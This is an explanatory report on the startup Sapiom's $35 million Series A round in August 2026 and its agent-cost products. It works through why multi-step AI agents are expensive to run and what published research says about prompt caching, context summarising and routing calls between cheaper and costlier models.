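# Sapiom's $35 million funding round and the cost of running AI agents

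## What Sapiom is and what was announced in August 2026

Sapiom is a San Francisco startup that sells software and computing services for running AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. On 5 August 2026 Sapiom (2026) announced that it had raised $35 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital after its seed round. The venture firm Dragonfly led the round, which brought Sapiom's total funding to $50 million. Dragonfly partner Haseeb Qureshi joined Sapiom's board.

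Sapiom's pitch that day was that it could lower costs. In a longer post, founder and chief executive Ilan Zerbib wrote that one customer's monthly bill for AI models had fallen from about $1.2 million to about $100,000 (Sapiom, 2026). Anthropic, one of the model makers whose bills Sapiom offers to reduce, is among its investors.

### The terms of the round

Sapiom named eleven investors: Dragonfly, Accel, Gradient, Coinbase Ventures, Operator Collective, Formus Capital, VanEck Ventures, Okta Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and Array Ventures. Dragonfly and VanEck Ventures were new, and the other nine had invested in the seed round six months earlier.

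It is less clear who invested in the new round. Sapiom's release listed the first seven firms as leading or taking part, and credited the last four, including Anthropic, with "continued backing". Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented Sapiom, named only the first seven. The other four may have kept their existing shares without investing more. But The Next Web's *A startup that slashes AI agent bills just raised $35M* says Anthropic returned for the Series A, and a law firm's notice need not list every small investment. Sapiom has not published what each investor contributed.

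Neither Sapiom, Sidley, nor the press reports of the round gave a valuation, so an outsider cannot work out what share of the company the $35 million bought. The announcement also omits revenue, which makes it hard to judge how much business Sapiom's usage figures represent.

Qureshi's stated reason for investing was more about control than the price of models. He called agents "employees with no manager and no budget" and argued that a company has to check their spending when they act, because a dashboard can only report it afterwards.

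### An agent at work

Zerbib gives the example of a customer-support agent that has settled a complaint and now needs to text the customer a confirmation, which costs one cent. The steps before the text might go as follows. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The agent's software sends that message to an AI model, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The software looks it up and sends the result back to the model, which replies with a request to ship a replacement and, in its next reply, a request to send the text. Each message the software sends to the model, together with the reply, is a model call. The whole sequence from complaint to text message is one run.

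The text message has a fixed price, while the price of each model call depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Model makers measure that text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and Sapiom uses "inference bill" to mean what a customer pays for models to read and write tokens.

The price of a token depends heavily on the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable available, and its maker usually charges a high price per token. An open-weight model is one whose maker has published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run it. A support agent could use either kind, or use a frontier model for an awkward complaint and a cheaper one for a lookup, and Sapiom's August products depend on that choice.

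### From payments to cost

Zerbib worked in payments before founding Sapiom in San Francisco in 2025. He co-founded Earny, whose software spotted price drops and claimed refunds for shoppers, then spent nearly five years at the e-commerce company Shopify, where he led payments engineering. Sapiom, which did not initially focus on AI model bills, announced its seed round on 6 February 2026.

Sapiom's premise then was that agents were already clever enough but had no way to pay for things. Zerbib (2026), in *Sapiom Raises $15.75M to Give AI Agents Trusted Access*, pointed out that an agent could write code and plan a marketing campaign but could not buy the servers to run the code or the text messages for the campaign. Such services are sold through an API, a channel by which one program uses another, and a person normally has to open the account, enter a card and look after the key that works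 as a password. Sapiom would handle all of that and let the agent spend within limits. At launch, the product let agents use tools such as web search on a pay-as-you-go basis and gave them access to more than 400 AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sapiom reels in $15.75M to equip AI agents with payment features* (2026). Sapiom was therefore reselling model access from the start, but it did not pitch that access as cheaper. Zerbib instead promised to get more out of "the models you're already paying for".

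Accounts of this round differ slightly. Zerbib and the law firm, Sidley (2026), both put it at $15.75 million, while the August release rounds it down to $15 million to reach a total of $50 million. Zerbib thanked individual investors from Shopify, OpenAI, GitHub and other companies, whereas Sidley listed the companies themselves as the investors. Zerbib's version is more plausible, since "angel" investors are normally private individuals. Sidley also described Sapiom as a maker of AI assistants for the financial services industry, which matches nothing in Zerbib's account.

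By June, Sapiom was describing itself more broadly. *Sapiom Acquires Fewsats to Accelerate the Execution Engine for AI* (Zerbib, 2026) announced the purchase of Fewsats, a startup that let AI systems make payments of less than a cent as well as ordinary card and bank payments. Fewsats' founder, Jordi Montes, joined Sapiom to lead payments. But Zerbib now called Sapiom an "execution platform", and he mentioned "dynamic routing" and a managed service for running agents, both of which became products in August.

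Zerbib explained the change in his August post. Sapiom had taken on a customer running 34,000 agents a day, whose staff needed much more than a way to pay. They had to keep agents going through failures, restrict what each one could reach and account for every dollar. Zerbib concluded that payments had been one piece of a larger problem. This explanation is reasonable, and startups often find their product this way. But it doesn't quite fit his later statement in the post that Sapiom "started with cost", since he had written a few paragraphs earlier that it started with agents' inability to pay for things.

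Sapiom also changed its description of its seed round to fit its August products. In the original February account, Sapiom said the money was for access to paid services. On its blog index of 19 September, *Notes from the execution layer*, it described the round as funding "the infrastructure agents run on", and in a rewritten account of the round it said the money was for what an agent needs once it stops being a demo. Anyone who read only the later version would think Sapiom had planned the August products from the start.

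Reports also differ on the company's age. In its release, Sapiom said it had been founded eleven months earlier and had launched six months earlier, and PYMNTS's *Sapiom Secures $35 Million to Help Companies Control AI Agent Costs* (2026) makes the same distinction. The Next Web said eleven months had passed since the launch, but later in the same article gave the figure as six. The release is correct, and the product had been on sale for half a year when the Series A closed.

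### Router, Agent Studio and Runtime

Sapiom launched three products alongside the funding. Router, which the company marketed under the heading *Reduce your agent costs in minutes*, receives each model call an agent makes and picks a model to answer it, aiming to avoid expensive models where a cheaper one will do. Agent Studio is a free program that developers run on their own computers to build, test and inspect an agent before deploying it. Runtime, the subject of Sapiom's *Run agents that wait, then resume*, runs finished agents on infrastructure Sapiom manages. It retries failed steps and pauses where a person has to approve something.

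Customers could use Router on its own. Zerbib wrote that most teams started with Router, and that an existing agent needed changes to only two lines, which set the address for its model calls and the key sent with them.

Runtime had its own prices, set out in Sapiom's *Build free. Pay when you scale*. Developers who signed up by the end of August got 50 free runs a day, and those who signed up later got ten. Each additional run cost $1. A $200 monthly plan covered 2,000 runs and charged 50 cents for each extra one. Zerbib called this simple billing per run, with models and tools included in the free runs. But when an agent in production called one of Sapiom's paid tools, the company also charged for that call at a separate published rate.

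### How big Sapiom is

Three figures describe the company's scale. None has an outside check.

The largest figure is 270 million transactions since the February launch, which Sapiom gave in both its release and Zerbib's post without defining "transaction" in either. A transaction need not be a model call, because Sapiom's price list covered other services besides model access, which it billed by the token. It also sold generated images, audio clips, web searches at $0.006 each, extractions of web page content at $0.01 and phone verification codes at $0.015. Zerbib also wrote that the platform records every model call, tool call and retry. If Sapiom counted those records as transactions, the 270 million would include searches, text messages and retries of failed steps. Sapiom's *REST API Introduction*, written for programmers, mentions transactions alongside payment authorisation and usage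 tracking, which is consistent with this broad meaning but doesn't confirm it.

A large count like this can represent little money. If all 270 million had been web searches at the August list price, customers would have paid about $1.6 million over six months. The real mix surely included more expensive things, but we can't tell from the count alone how many tokens passed through Sapiom or what they cost.

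The second figure differs between sources. Sapiom's release gave it as more than 100,000 agents running daily, but Zerbib's post gave it as more than 100,000 agent *runs* per day, and PYMNTS also reported runs. One agent may run hundreds of times a day, so the figure for runs is the more modest claim and the safer one to rely on.

The Series A came 180 days after the seed announcement, so 270 million transactions average 1.5 million a day. At 100,000 runs a day, that would be about 15 transactions per run, which is plausible for an agent that works in many steps. In the hiring notice at the end of its release, Sapiom also wrote of seeing "tens of millions" of agent executions, which is harder to reconcile with these figures. Even 100,000 runs on each of the 180 days would total only 18 million. Either the volume was near or above its August level almost from the first week, which would be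 unusual for a new product, or an execution is smaller than a run.

The customer with 34,000 agents a day would account for roughly a third of the daily total if Sapiom counted both figures in the same way. *Startup Sapiom routes clients' AI to lowest-cost tokens* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, put the number of customers at "a few thousand" without attributing the figure, which probably came from the company. With one customer that large, most of the others must have been small, and some may have been developers trying out the free plan.

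### Since August

Sapiom's emphasis has shifted again since the funding round. In July its documentation, as outlined in *For AI Tools*, covered search, verification, AI models and spending limits. On 19 September the company was still selling that range. Its *Launch Agent Studio from your terminal* offers developers the Studio program along with search, web scraping, code execution and messaging through a single account. The top post on its blog that day was a letter about three weeks of customer calls and the platform's future direction.

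By 15 October Sapiom had a different home page, *Payment infrastructure for a world of agents*, about letting AI products buy things for people, who set the limits and get a record of every purchase. It mentions the $35 million round but not Router or the price of models. In documentation from 25 November, Sapiom uses "transaction" to mean a single card purchase by an agent from a merchant, so the August count of 270 million cannot be compared with any figure the company might publish now.

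This looks like a return to the payments idea of February, when the agent was meant to buy services from other software, such as individual searches and text messages. The November agent instead goes through a merchant's checkout and pays with a person's saved card.

It is unclear whether Sapiom still offers Router. The company was selling it on 5 August and does not appear to have announced its withdrawal since. Its absence from the home page is weak evidence because the page is short, and existing customers may well still be using it. The absence of model routing from the November documentation is stronger evidence, because a new customer would need instructions to connect. Sapiom has most likely at least stopped looking for new Router customers, less than four months after presenting the product as its answer to the cost of agents.

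## Why agents cost so much to run

An AI model keeps nothing from one call to the next. After the parcel agent in Zerbib's example looks up the order, its software has to send the model everything so far to get the next step: the instructions, the list of tools, the customer's message, the model's own request to see the order, and the order itself. The text sent with each call is called the context. It grows with every step, and the agent's operator pays for the model to process the earlier text again each time.

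A chatbot conversation works the same way, but most are too short for this to matter much. Retool's *How tech leaders are handling AI cost management* cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that an agent's task uses about 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a single question. Long runs use far more than that.

### Adding up one run

Suppose the context starts at *s* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, counting both the model's reply and whatever the tool sends back. The first call reads *s* tokens, the next reads *s* + *a*, and call number *k* reads *s* + (*k* − 1)*a*. Over *n* calls the model reads the starting context *n* times. It reads the text from step one *n* − 1 times, the text from step two *n* − 2 times, and so on down to once. The whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1 add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so:

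total input = *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

In a long run, nearly all of the total comes from the second term, which grows with the square of *n*. Oz also says in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of a session's length.

An agent might start with a context of 5,000 tokens and add 2,000 at each step. These figures are modest. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the standard tools for operating a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent does anything, and an average web page adds about 2,500. On these assumptions, a run of 50 steps reads 2.7 million tokens, of which only 250,000 are the starting context. A run of 100 steps reads 10.4 million, nearly four times as many. Gartner's range of 5 to 30 times a single question would correspond to runs of only about four to ten steps.

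Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At that rate, input costs $21.60 for the 50-step run and $83.20 for the 100-step run.

Output adds little to the cost. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, output costs $1 over 50 steps and $2 over 100, even though an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The 500 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. It makes output tokens 0.93% of input tokens in the 50-step run, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives 0.97% for the same model across the testing company's own tasks.

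Retries raise the cost of a run disproportionately. When a tool returns an error, the model usually reads it and tries again, and the failed attempt stays in the record that every later call reads. Adding ten such steps to a 100-step run therefore increases the input by about 21%. Later retries also cost more. Repeating the first call costs 4 cents, while repeating the hundredth, which reads 203,000 tokens, costs $1.62. If the run fails and has to start from the beginning, the customer pays for the failed run as well as the new one.

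A single long document can also add a lot to the cost. Anthropic estimates that a large page of software documentation is about 25,000 tokens. If the agent opens one at step 10 of 100 and leaves it in the record, the model reads it 90 more times, which costs $18.

### Prompt caching

Most of that rereading is unnecessary work for the model maker too. When a model reads text, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the model maker can reuse the stored numbers. This is called prompt caching, and model makers charge less for the cached text.

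Storing text for Fable 5.2 costs $10 per million tokens for five minutes, a little more than ordinary input, or $16 for an hour. Reading it back costs $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the ordinary input price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

With caching, each call in the worked example stores only the new tokens and reads the rest at the low rate. Over 100 steps, the agent stores 203,000 tokens for $2.03 and reads back 10.2 million for $2.04. With $2 of output, the run costs $6.07 instead of $85.20, a saving of 93%. The 50-step run costs $2.55 instead of $22.60, a saving of 89%. Caching changes neither the model nor the text it reads. Cost also grows more slowly with the length of the run, since doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 2.4 instead of 3.8.

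Anyone whose long-running agent has never used caching can therefore cut costs more than tenfold by adding it. In Sapiom's headline case, a customer's bill fell from $1.2 million to $100,000 a month. How impressive that is depends partly on whether the customer was already using caching.

Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That lowered the price from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens on the Fable model of the time. In August, when Sapiom announced its round, the cached 100-step run would have cost about $15.23. Anthropic's price cuts alone have since reduced that cost by 60%.

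Each number stored in the cache depends on all the text before it, so a change near the top of the context, such as today's time in the instructions, makes everything stored after it useless. Stored text also expires, so if a slow tool or a person's approval holds up the agent for more than five minutes late in the run, the software has to store some 200,000 tokens again. That costs about $2, while reading them from the cache would have cost 4 cents. Storing everything for an hour avoids this and adds $1.22 to the run.

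Caching doesn't help every agent this much. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent codes for an hour with Claude Opus 5, an older and cheaper model, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 15,000. Caching 40,000 of the input tokens lowers the bill from about 71 cents to 53, or 26%. The saving is smaller because the session is short and the model writes a lot, so output made up more than half of the cost before caching.

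### Shortening the context

The other remedy is to send the model less. An agent's software can delete old tool results, keep only the relevant part of a page, or have the model summarise the record so far and continue from the summary. It can also give a side task to a second agent, which starts with an empty record and returns only its answer.

If the model condenses the record to 3,000 tokens after every 25 steps of the 100-step run, input falls from 10.4 million tokens to about 3.3 million, including the three extra calls that produce the summaries. The table shows what this would cost at Fable 5.2's rates, with and without caching. The last row assumes the starting instructions stay in the cache throughout.

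| 100-step run | Input | Output | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, no caching | $83.20 | $2.00 | $85.20 | – |
| Summary every 25 steps | $26.37 | $2.36 | $28.73 | 66% |
| Caching | $4.07 | $2.00 | $6.07 | 93% |
| Caching and summaries | $2.74 | $2.36 | $5.10 | 94% |

Shortening the context with summaries cuts the bill by two-thirds on its own, but saves only another dollar or so once caching is in place, because the tokens it removes are already very cheap. Unlike caching, it also risks leaving out something the agent needs at step 80, which the agent must then spend steps finding again. Summaries are more worthwhile on models with a smaller caching discount. Most older Claude models still charge 10% of the input price for cached text, compared with 2.5% on Fable 5.2.

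After both measures, most of the remaining cost comes from generating the model's new text and storing each new tool result once. To cut the cost much further, a company has to pay less for each new token or have the agent do less.

### Fewer tokens, cheaper tokens, fewer runs

A company's monthly bill for models is the number of runs times the average number of tokens per run times the average price per token. The company can reduce any of the three, and halving all three cuts the bill to an eighth.

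Shortening the context reduces the number of tokens used, and so does lowering a model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. Franzen reports that on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High setting and $44.70 at Max, where it scored lower than at the cheaper setting just below.

Caching lowers the price of the tokens a model reads without reducing their number. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, but this suits agents badly because an agent needs each reply before it can choose its next step. The larger opportunity is to use a cheaper model, and Sapiom's Router looks for one. However, a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for ordinary input and output, but on FrontierCode it needed its Max setting to get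 nearly the same score as Fable at High. At that setting, Opus averaged $12.82 per task, almost twice as much as Fable at High.

Reducing the number of runs is partly a matter of management. The startup Larridin described a customer where one engineer accounted for about 65% of a team's AI spending in one week, according to Dina (2026), in *Larridin raises $30M to measure what companies get from AI spending*. Caching and a better choice of model would have cut that engineer's costs, but somebody would still have had to ask whether the work was worth doing. Uber instead capped spending on coding agents at $1,500 per employee a month after its engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Consulting.us' *As AI usage matures, leaders facing pressure to show ROI*.

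### How many companies felt it in 2026

The most quoted figure is that unexpected AI expenses changed a business decision at 62% of organisations within a year. Goldman's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) attributes it only to "a new study". It comes from Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), the press release for an annual survey that Mavvrik ran with the research firm Benchmarkit. The survey covered 396 enterprises in software, finance, retail, manufacturing and other industries in April and May, according to Channel Insider's *AI Cost Overruns Force Board Escalations and Spending Freezes*. Mavvrik sells software for managing AI costs, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

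The survey also covered more than agents, including models, cloud servers, chips, developer tools and private infrastructure. CFO Dive reports that 43% of the companies named token costs as a top source of surprise, which is a large share but lower than the 62% figure.

Reports differ on which companies the survey's other percentages cover. According to Mavvrik's headline, 40% of companies escalated a surprise cost to the board and a quarter cancelled a programme. Goldman and CFO Dive apply the same percentages only to the 62% of companies that had been surprised, which would make them about 25% and 16% of all companies. They also say the smaller group delayed *or* cancelled an initiative. The lower figures are safer to use until someone confirms which companies the percentages cover.

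Other surveys gave even higher numbers. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 89% of organisations told the data software company Cloudera they had scaled back or redesigned AI plans this year because of token costs. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. The McKinsey figure includes both companies that overspent because prices were higher than expected and those whose staff liked the product and used it more than planned.

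Albergotti wrote in his report on Sapiom that only 7% of more than 2,100 executives could point to established returns from AI. The figure comes from KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), an online survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries, at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue. It reflects how far along they said their organisations were with AI, not what agents cost to run. KPMG asked which of six phases best described their organisation's "AI journey", from early research to "established ROI" (return on investment), and 7% picked the last. The other 93% picked an earlier phase, without saying that AI had produced no return. In the same survey, 76% of leaders agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value.

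KPMG's survey also asked whether organisations had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents "because the expected costs began to outweigh the value generated". Some 49% had delayed or scaled back, and another 22% had questioned the decision without changing anything. This is probably the best evidence that cost was limiting the use of agents in 2026, because the question was specifically about agents and the sample was large. However, KPMG sells advice on the subject, and the respondents were reporting their own impressions.

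In October 2025, Forrester (2025) predicted that enterprises would defer a quarter of their planned AI spending to 2027 because returns were weak. In Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, only 15% of AI decision-makers said AI had lifted their organisation's operating earnings over the previous year, and fewer than a third could connect it to changes in profit and loss. Nobody has measured the outcome of this widely quoted forecast, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't fit it well. KPMG found that average planned spending was steady, at $188 million compared with $186 million a quarter earlier, and McKinsey's respondents were overspending. Individual projects may still have been delayed.

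Gartner (2025) forecast in June that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It did not say how much of the 40% each cause would account for. The release also cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which asked how much their organisations had invested, so the forecast is not a survey result. Part of Gartner's argument was that models at the time could not reliably pursue complex goals. Models have improved greatly since, so that part of the argument is now weaker than the part about cost.

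*You just hired a million bad employees* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an unnamed AI firm told analysts at the bank UBS that its spending on Anthropic had been $20,000 in December and was about to pass $1 million in July, a fiftyfold rise in seven months. Such a rise could happen without fifty times as many runs. In the worked example without caching, lengthening each run from 10 steps to 82 is enough to multiply the input about fifty times. The firm said it did not want people to stop using the models, though it was adding alerts and planned to keep administrative staff off the most expensive ones.

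That firm had a high cost but apparently thought the spending was worthwhile. Forrester's typical company got a poor return regardless of how much it spent. Sapiom's products can help the first kind of company directly, and they can rescue a project whose value falls only a little short of its cost, but not an agent whose work nobody needs. Many companies may not know which position they are in, since 84% of chief financial officers struggle to measure the return on AI, according to Gartner's *Rein in AI spend* (2026).

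## How a router chooses a model for each call

To save money without lowering the quality of the work, Sapiom's Router has to identify the cheapest capable model for each call before any model has answered.

### One request through Sapiom Router

The parcel agent's software normally sends each model call to a model maker's web address, with a key and the name of a model. To use Router, the developer changes the address and key to Sapiom's. Messages stay in the format OpenAI uses for its models, so the rest of the agent's code doesn't have to change. Sapiom's sample request leaves out the model name because Router chooses the model.

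Router chooses a model for each request based on the task's requirements, cost, quality, latency (how long the reply takes), reliability, availability and the customer's policy, which limits the models it may pick. A diagram on Sapiom's product page also lists input size and context size. Among the allowed models, a simple task goes to what Sapiom calls an efficient model, a "mid-weight" task to a mid-tier model and a hard task to a frontier model. Looking up an order is presumably simple, while a dispute over a damaged antique might be hard.

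The diagram includes a retry route, a fallback route and a "policy hold", which Sapiom doesn't explain there. In products of this kind, a fallback normally sends the call to another model when the chosen one is unavailable, and a hold probably stops a call that the customer's policy forbids. When a model replies, Router returns the reply to the agent and records the call's cost, route and details of how it ran.

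Sapiom's product page doesn't explain how Router tells a simple task from a hard one. The list of factors doesn't explain it either, because Router has to estimate the quality of a reply before the reply exists. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives somewhat more detail about a similar product in *How to Use Inference Router*. Customers can set the router to favor cost or quality, each reply names the model that produced it, and a control panel shows how often the router switched models or kept the current one. But the document doesn't give the router's decision rule, so the published research is the best guide to what such a product can do.

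### Rules, predictors and cascades

A developer can set fixed rules for which model does which kind of work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes several examples. Cline lets users choose one model for planning and another for carrying out the plan, and OpenCode allows a different model for each helper agent. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover change models when they retry a task. Such rules are cheap and predictable, but they send easy and difficult plans to the same model.

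A predictor looks at the call itself. Its builder runs many questions through every candidate model, notes which ones each model got right and what they cost, and uses those records to estimate how each model would do on a new question. In the version set out by Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, the router picks the model with the highest value of:

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

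The customer chooses λ. When λ is zero, the router ignores cost, and higher values favour cheaper models. One of the simplest predictors is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which finds the *k* past questions most similar to the new one and averages how each model did on them.

A cascade tries a cheap model first. A check then decides whether the answer is good enough, and only if it isn't does the call go to a large model. The check might run a program's tests, ask another model for its opinion, or put the question to the cheap model several times to see whether its answers agree. Every call pays for the small model and the check, and a share *e* of calls also pays for the large model. The average cost is therefore:

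c_small + c_check + *e* × c_large

Suppose the small model costs $0.05 a call, the check $0.02 and the large model $1, and the check escalates a fifth of calls. The average is then $0.05 + $0.02 + 0.2 × $1 = $0.27, or 73% less than always using the large model. The saving disappears when the average equals c_large, which happens at:

*e* = 1 − (c_small + c_check) / c_large

Here the limit is 93%, which leaves plenty of room for error. But if the small model cost half as much as the large one, as Opus 5.5 does per token compared with Fable 5.2, the limit would be 48%. A cascade is not always cheaper than calling the large model directly, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) also points out.

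The formula leaves out quality, which depends on the check. If two models are each right half the time, independently of each other, a perfect check raises accuracy to 75%, because the large model retries every call the small one got wrong. A check that approves every answer lowers the cost to 7 cents in the example but leaves the customer with the small model's mistakes. A low escalation rate therefore doesn't prove that a cascade works. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) proposes a fairer test: comparing the cascade with one that escalates the same share of calls at random.

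### Savings on single questions and single tool calls

Research on routing began with single questions. FrugalGPT (2023) used a cascade that worked up from small models to large ones. RouteLLM (2024) chose between a weak and a strong model using a predictor trained on records of which answers people preferred.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested both, along with newer routers, in *LLMRouterBench*. To test cost, they used 13 models and about 12,400 questions from ten datasets, and compared each router with GPT-5, the most accurate single model. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, close to the "up to 30%" that companies claimed in Goldman's article on routers. Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything, and FrugalGPT was among those that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models,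 scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, so its result isn't directly comparable.

More elaborate predictors have not helped much. Li argued in 2025 that a well-tuned kNN matches or beats them. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on five sets of questions and found kNN at or near the top on all five. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. Even the best were between 10.6 and 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would always pick a model that gets the question right.

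Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are good in general, not which will succeed on a given question. In one set, the questions that few models could answer made up 14% of the total but caused 65% of the shortfall. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-trained text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. So a company like Sapiom is unlikely to get far ahead with a better predictor alone. It might do better with records of its customers' own calls, but a rival's kNN could use similar records just as well.

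Agents mostly make tool calls, where a wrong digit matters more than a clumsy sentence. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, uses a small trained predictor to choose among eight models for such calls. On about 9,700 test calls, the predictor got 78.3% right and cost 59% less than GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model, which got 75.6% right. kNN got 76.5% right and cost slightly more than the predictor. On a separate dataset that neither had learned from, the two were equally accurate, and the predictor cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.3-chat.

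OpenRouter's co-founder Chris Clark explains savings like these by saying that many tasks are "intelligence-saturated", meaning that an older model already does them as well as the newest one. The test he described to Goldman is to move an agent to each new frontier model and see whether its work improves. The data from Agarwal and colleagues fit this idea fairly well. On 27% of the test calls, all eight models were right, so the cheapest would have been enough. On another 14% all eight failed, so paying for a better one would not have helped. The choice of model still mattered on most calls, the remaining 59%. On the separate dataset, though, all eight models succeeded on 74%, so the saturated share of an agent's work evidently varies a lot with the kind of work.

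### Switching models in the middle of a run

A router for single questions can choose a model for each one separately. But during an agent's run, the current model has usually cached the record of earlier steps, and a different model would have to read it from the beginning. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching lowers agents' bills by 41% to 80% across three model makers. A router that switches models too often can lose much of those savings.

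In the 100-step example, the record is 103,000 tokens long by call 50. With caching, that call costs about 6 cents on Fable 5.2. Suppose a cheaper model costs $1 per million input tokens, an eighth of Fable's price, and $5 per million output tokens. It has no cached copy of the record, so reading the record would cost about 10 cents, or 13 cents if the text were also cached for later calls. Switching for that one call would raise the bill. If the router kept using the cheaper model and cached text were discounted by 90%, the switch would recover its extra cost by the third call. Returning to Fable after its cache had expired would cost more than $1.

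*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) derives a general rule that switching to a cheaper model for a single call saves money only if that model's ordinary input price is below the expensive model's price for *cached* text. For Fable 5.2, that threshold is $0.20 per million tokens. At the more common caching discount of 90%, switching to a model with a fifth of the expensive model's list price adds to the cost, even though it seems to offer an 80% saving.

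Kumar and Pandey also recalculated the cost of 600 recorded runs by coding agents, which typically took 60 to 134 calls. With near-perfect caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and a calculation that ignored caching overstated the cost about sevenfold. This casts doubt on some published savings, such as the 72% that *AgentRouter* (2026) reports from choosing among four price levels at each step. Kumar and Pandey note that the paper gives prices only for output tokens, and its runs had just 4 to 12 steps.

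Agarwal and colleagues got a more favourable result for choosing a model afresh on every turn, which was still the best policy when they included caching. Staying with the current model while it seemed adequate cost 7.3% more at similar accuracy. Choosing once at the start cost 19% less but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The two results are probably compatible, because the conversations in this study were much shorter, averaging about two turns each in the largest multi-turn set.

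A router can also take the cache into account. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a router that estimates how much of the conversation each model still has cached, including models the router last used several turns earlier. DigitalOcean says its router tries to preserve cached context. Sapiom lists context size among Router's factors but doesn't mention the cache on the product page.

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the main model and give a cheaper one only a small side task, such as summarising a long tool result. Kumar and Pandey calculated that this saved 11% to 19% when the agent did it for nearly every result. Cutting the results short saved just as much, but the researchers did not measure whether either method harmed the agent's work.

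### When the cheaper model costs more

Tomás Hernando Kofman, chief executive of the routing company Not Diamond, warned in Goldman's article that choosing the wrong small model at the wrong time can be expensive, because small models may take longer to do the same work. His company sells a product meant to prevent this mistake, but there is good evidence that it happens.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues measured it at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in *The Handoff Tax* (2026). They ran coding agents 58,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a repair works. Each experiment paired a cheap model with an expensive one from the same company, either Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the cheap model started and the expensive one took over partway. The table gives averages for tasks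 long enough for a switch, and the costs account for caching.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku throughout | 60.7% | $0.40 | 80 |
| Opus throughout | 79.2% | $0.72 | 31 |
| Haiku starts, Opus continues | 69.2% | $1.61 | 74 |
| Haiku starts, Opus starts again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 78 |
| Luna throughout | 58.7% | $0.06 | 14 |
| Sol throughout | 83.7% | $0.47 | 17 |
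| Luna starts, Sol continues | 67.5% | $0.36 | 17 |
| Luna starts, Sol starts again | 83.7% | $0.51 | 27 |

A step with Haiku costs about a fifth as much as one with Opus, but Haiku takes so many more steps that the whole task costs more than half as much as it does with Opus. Luna takes slightly fewer steps than Sol, so it keeps nearly all of its price advantage over a whole task. A router that chooses models by list price doesn't account for this difference.

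Letting Opus continue from Haiku's work was the worst choice for the Claude models. It cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start and solved fewer tasks. Much of the extra cost probably came from Opus reading Haiku's long record, since having Haiku summarise it first cut the cost to $0.75. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again was also cheaper than continuing and solved more tasks, although Ganz and colleagues assumed that a fresh start would do exactly as well as Opus alone.

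These figures also show that a cascade may save little when the cheap model is slow. Suppose Haiku runs every task to the end, and a free, perfect check sends its failures to Opus. Haiku fails on 39% of these tasks, so the average cost per task is $0.40 + 0.39 × $0.72 = $0.68, only 5% less than using Opus throughout. The same calculation for Luna and Sol gives $0.25, a saving of 46%. Both savings are probably overestimates, because the tasks the cheap model fails are likely to be harder than average and to cost more to run on the expensive model.

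Switching down worked better. When Opus started and Haiku finished, the pair solved 65.6% of tasks for $0.51. On the same tasks, Haiku alone solved 54.6% for $0.41 and Opus alone solved 75.8% for $0.85. The pair was better value than splitting the tasks between the two models at random. The OpenAI result is less convincing, though Ganz and colleagues call it favourable too. Sol followed by Luna solved 81.0% for $0.41, but based on each model's averages, a company could solve slightly more tasks for the same money by giving about 86% of them to Sol and the rest to Luna.

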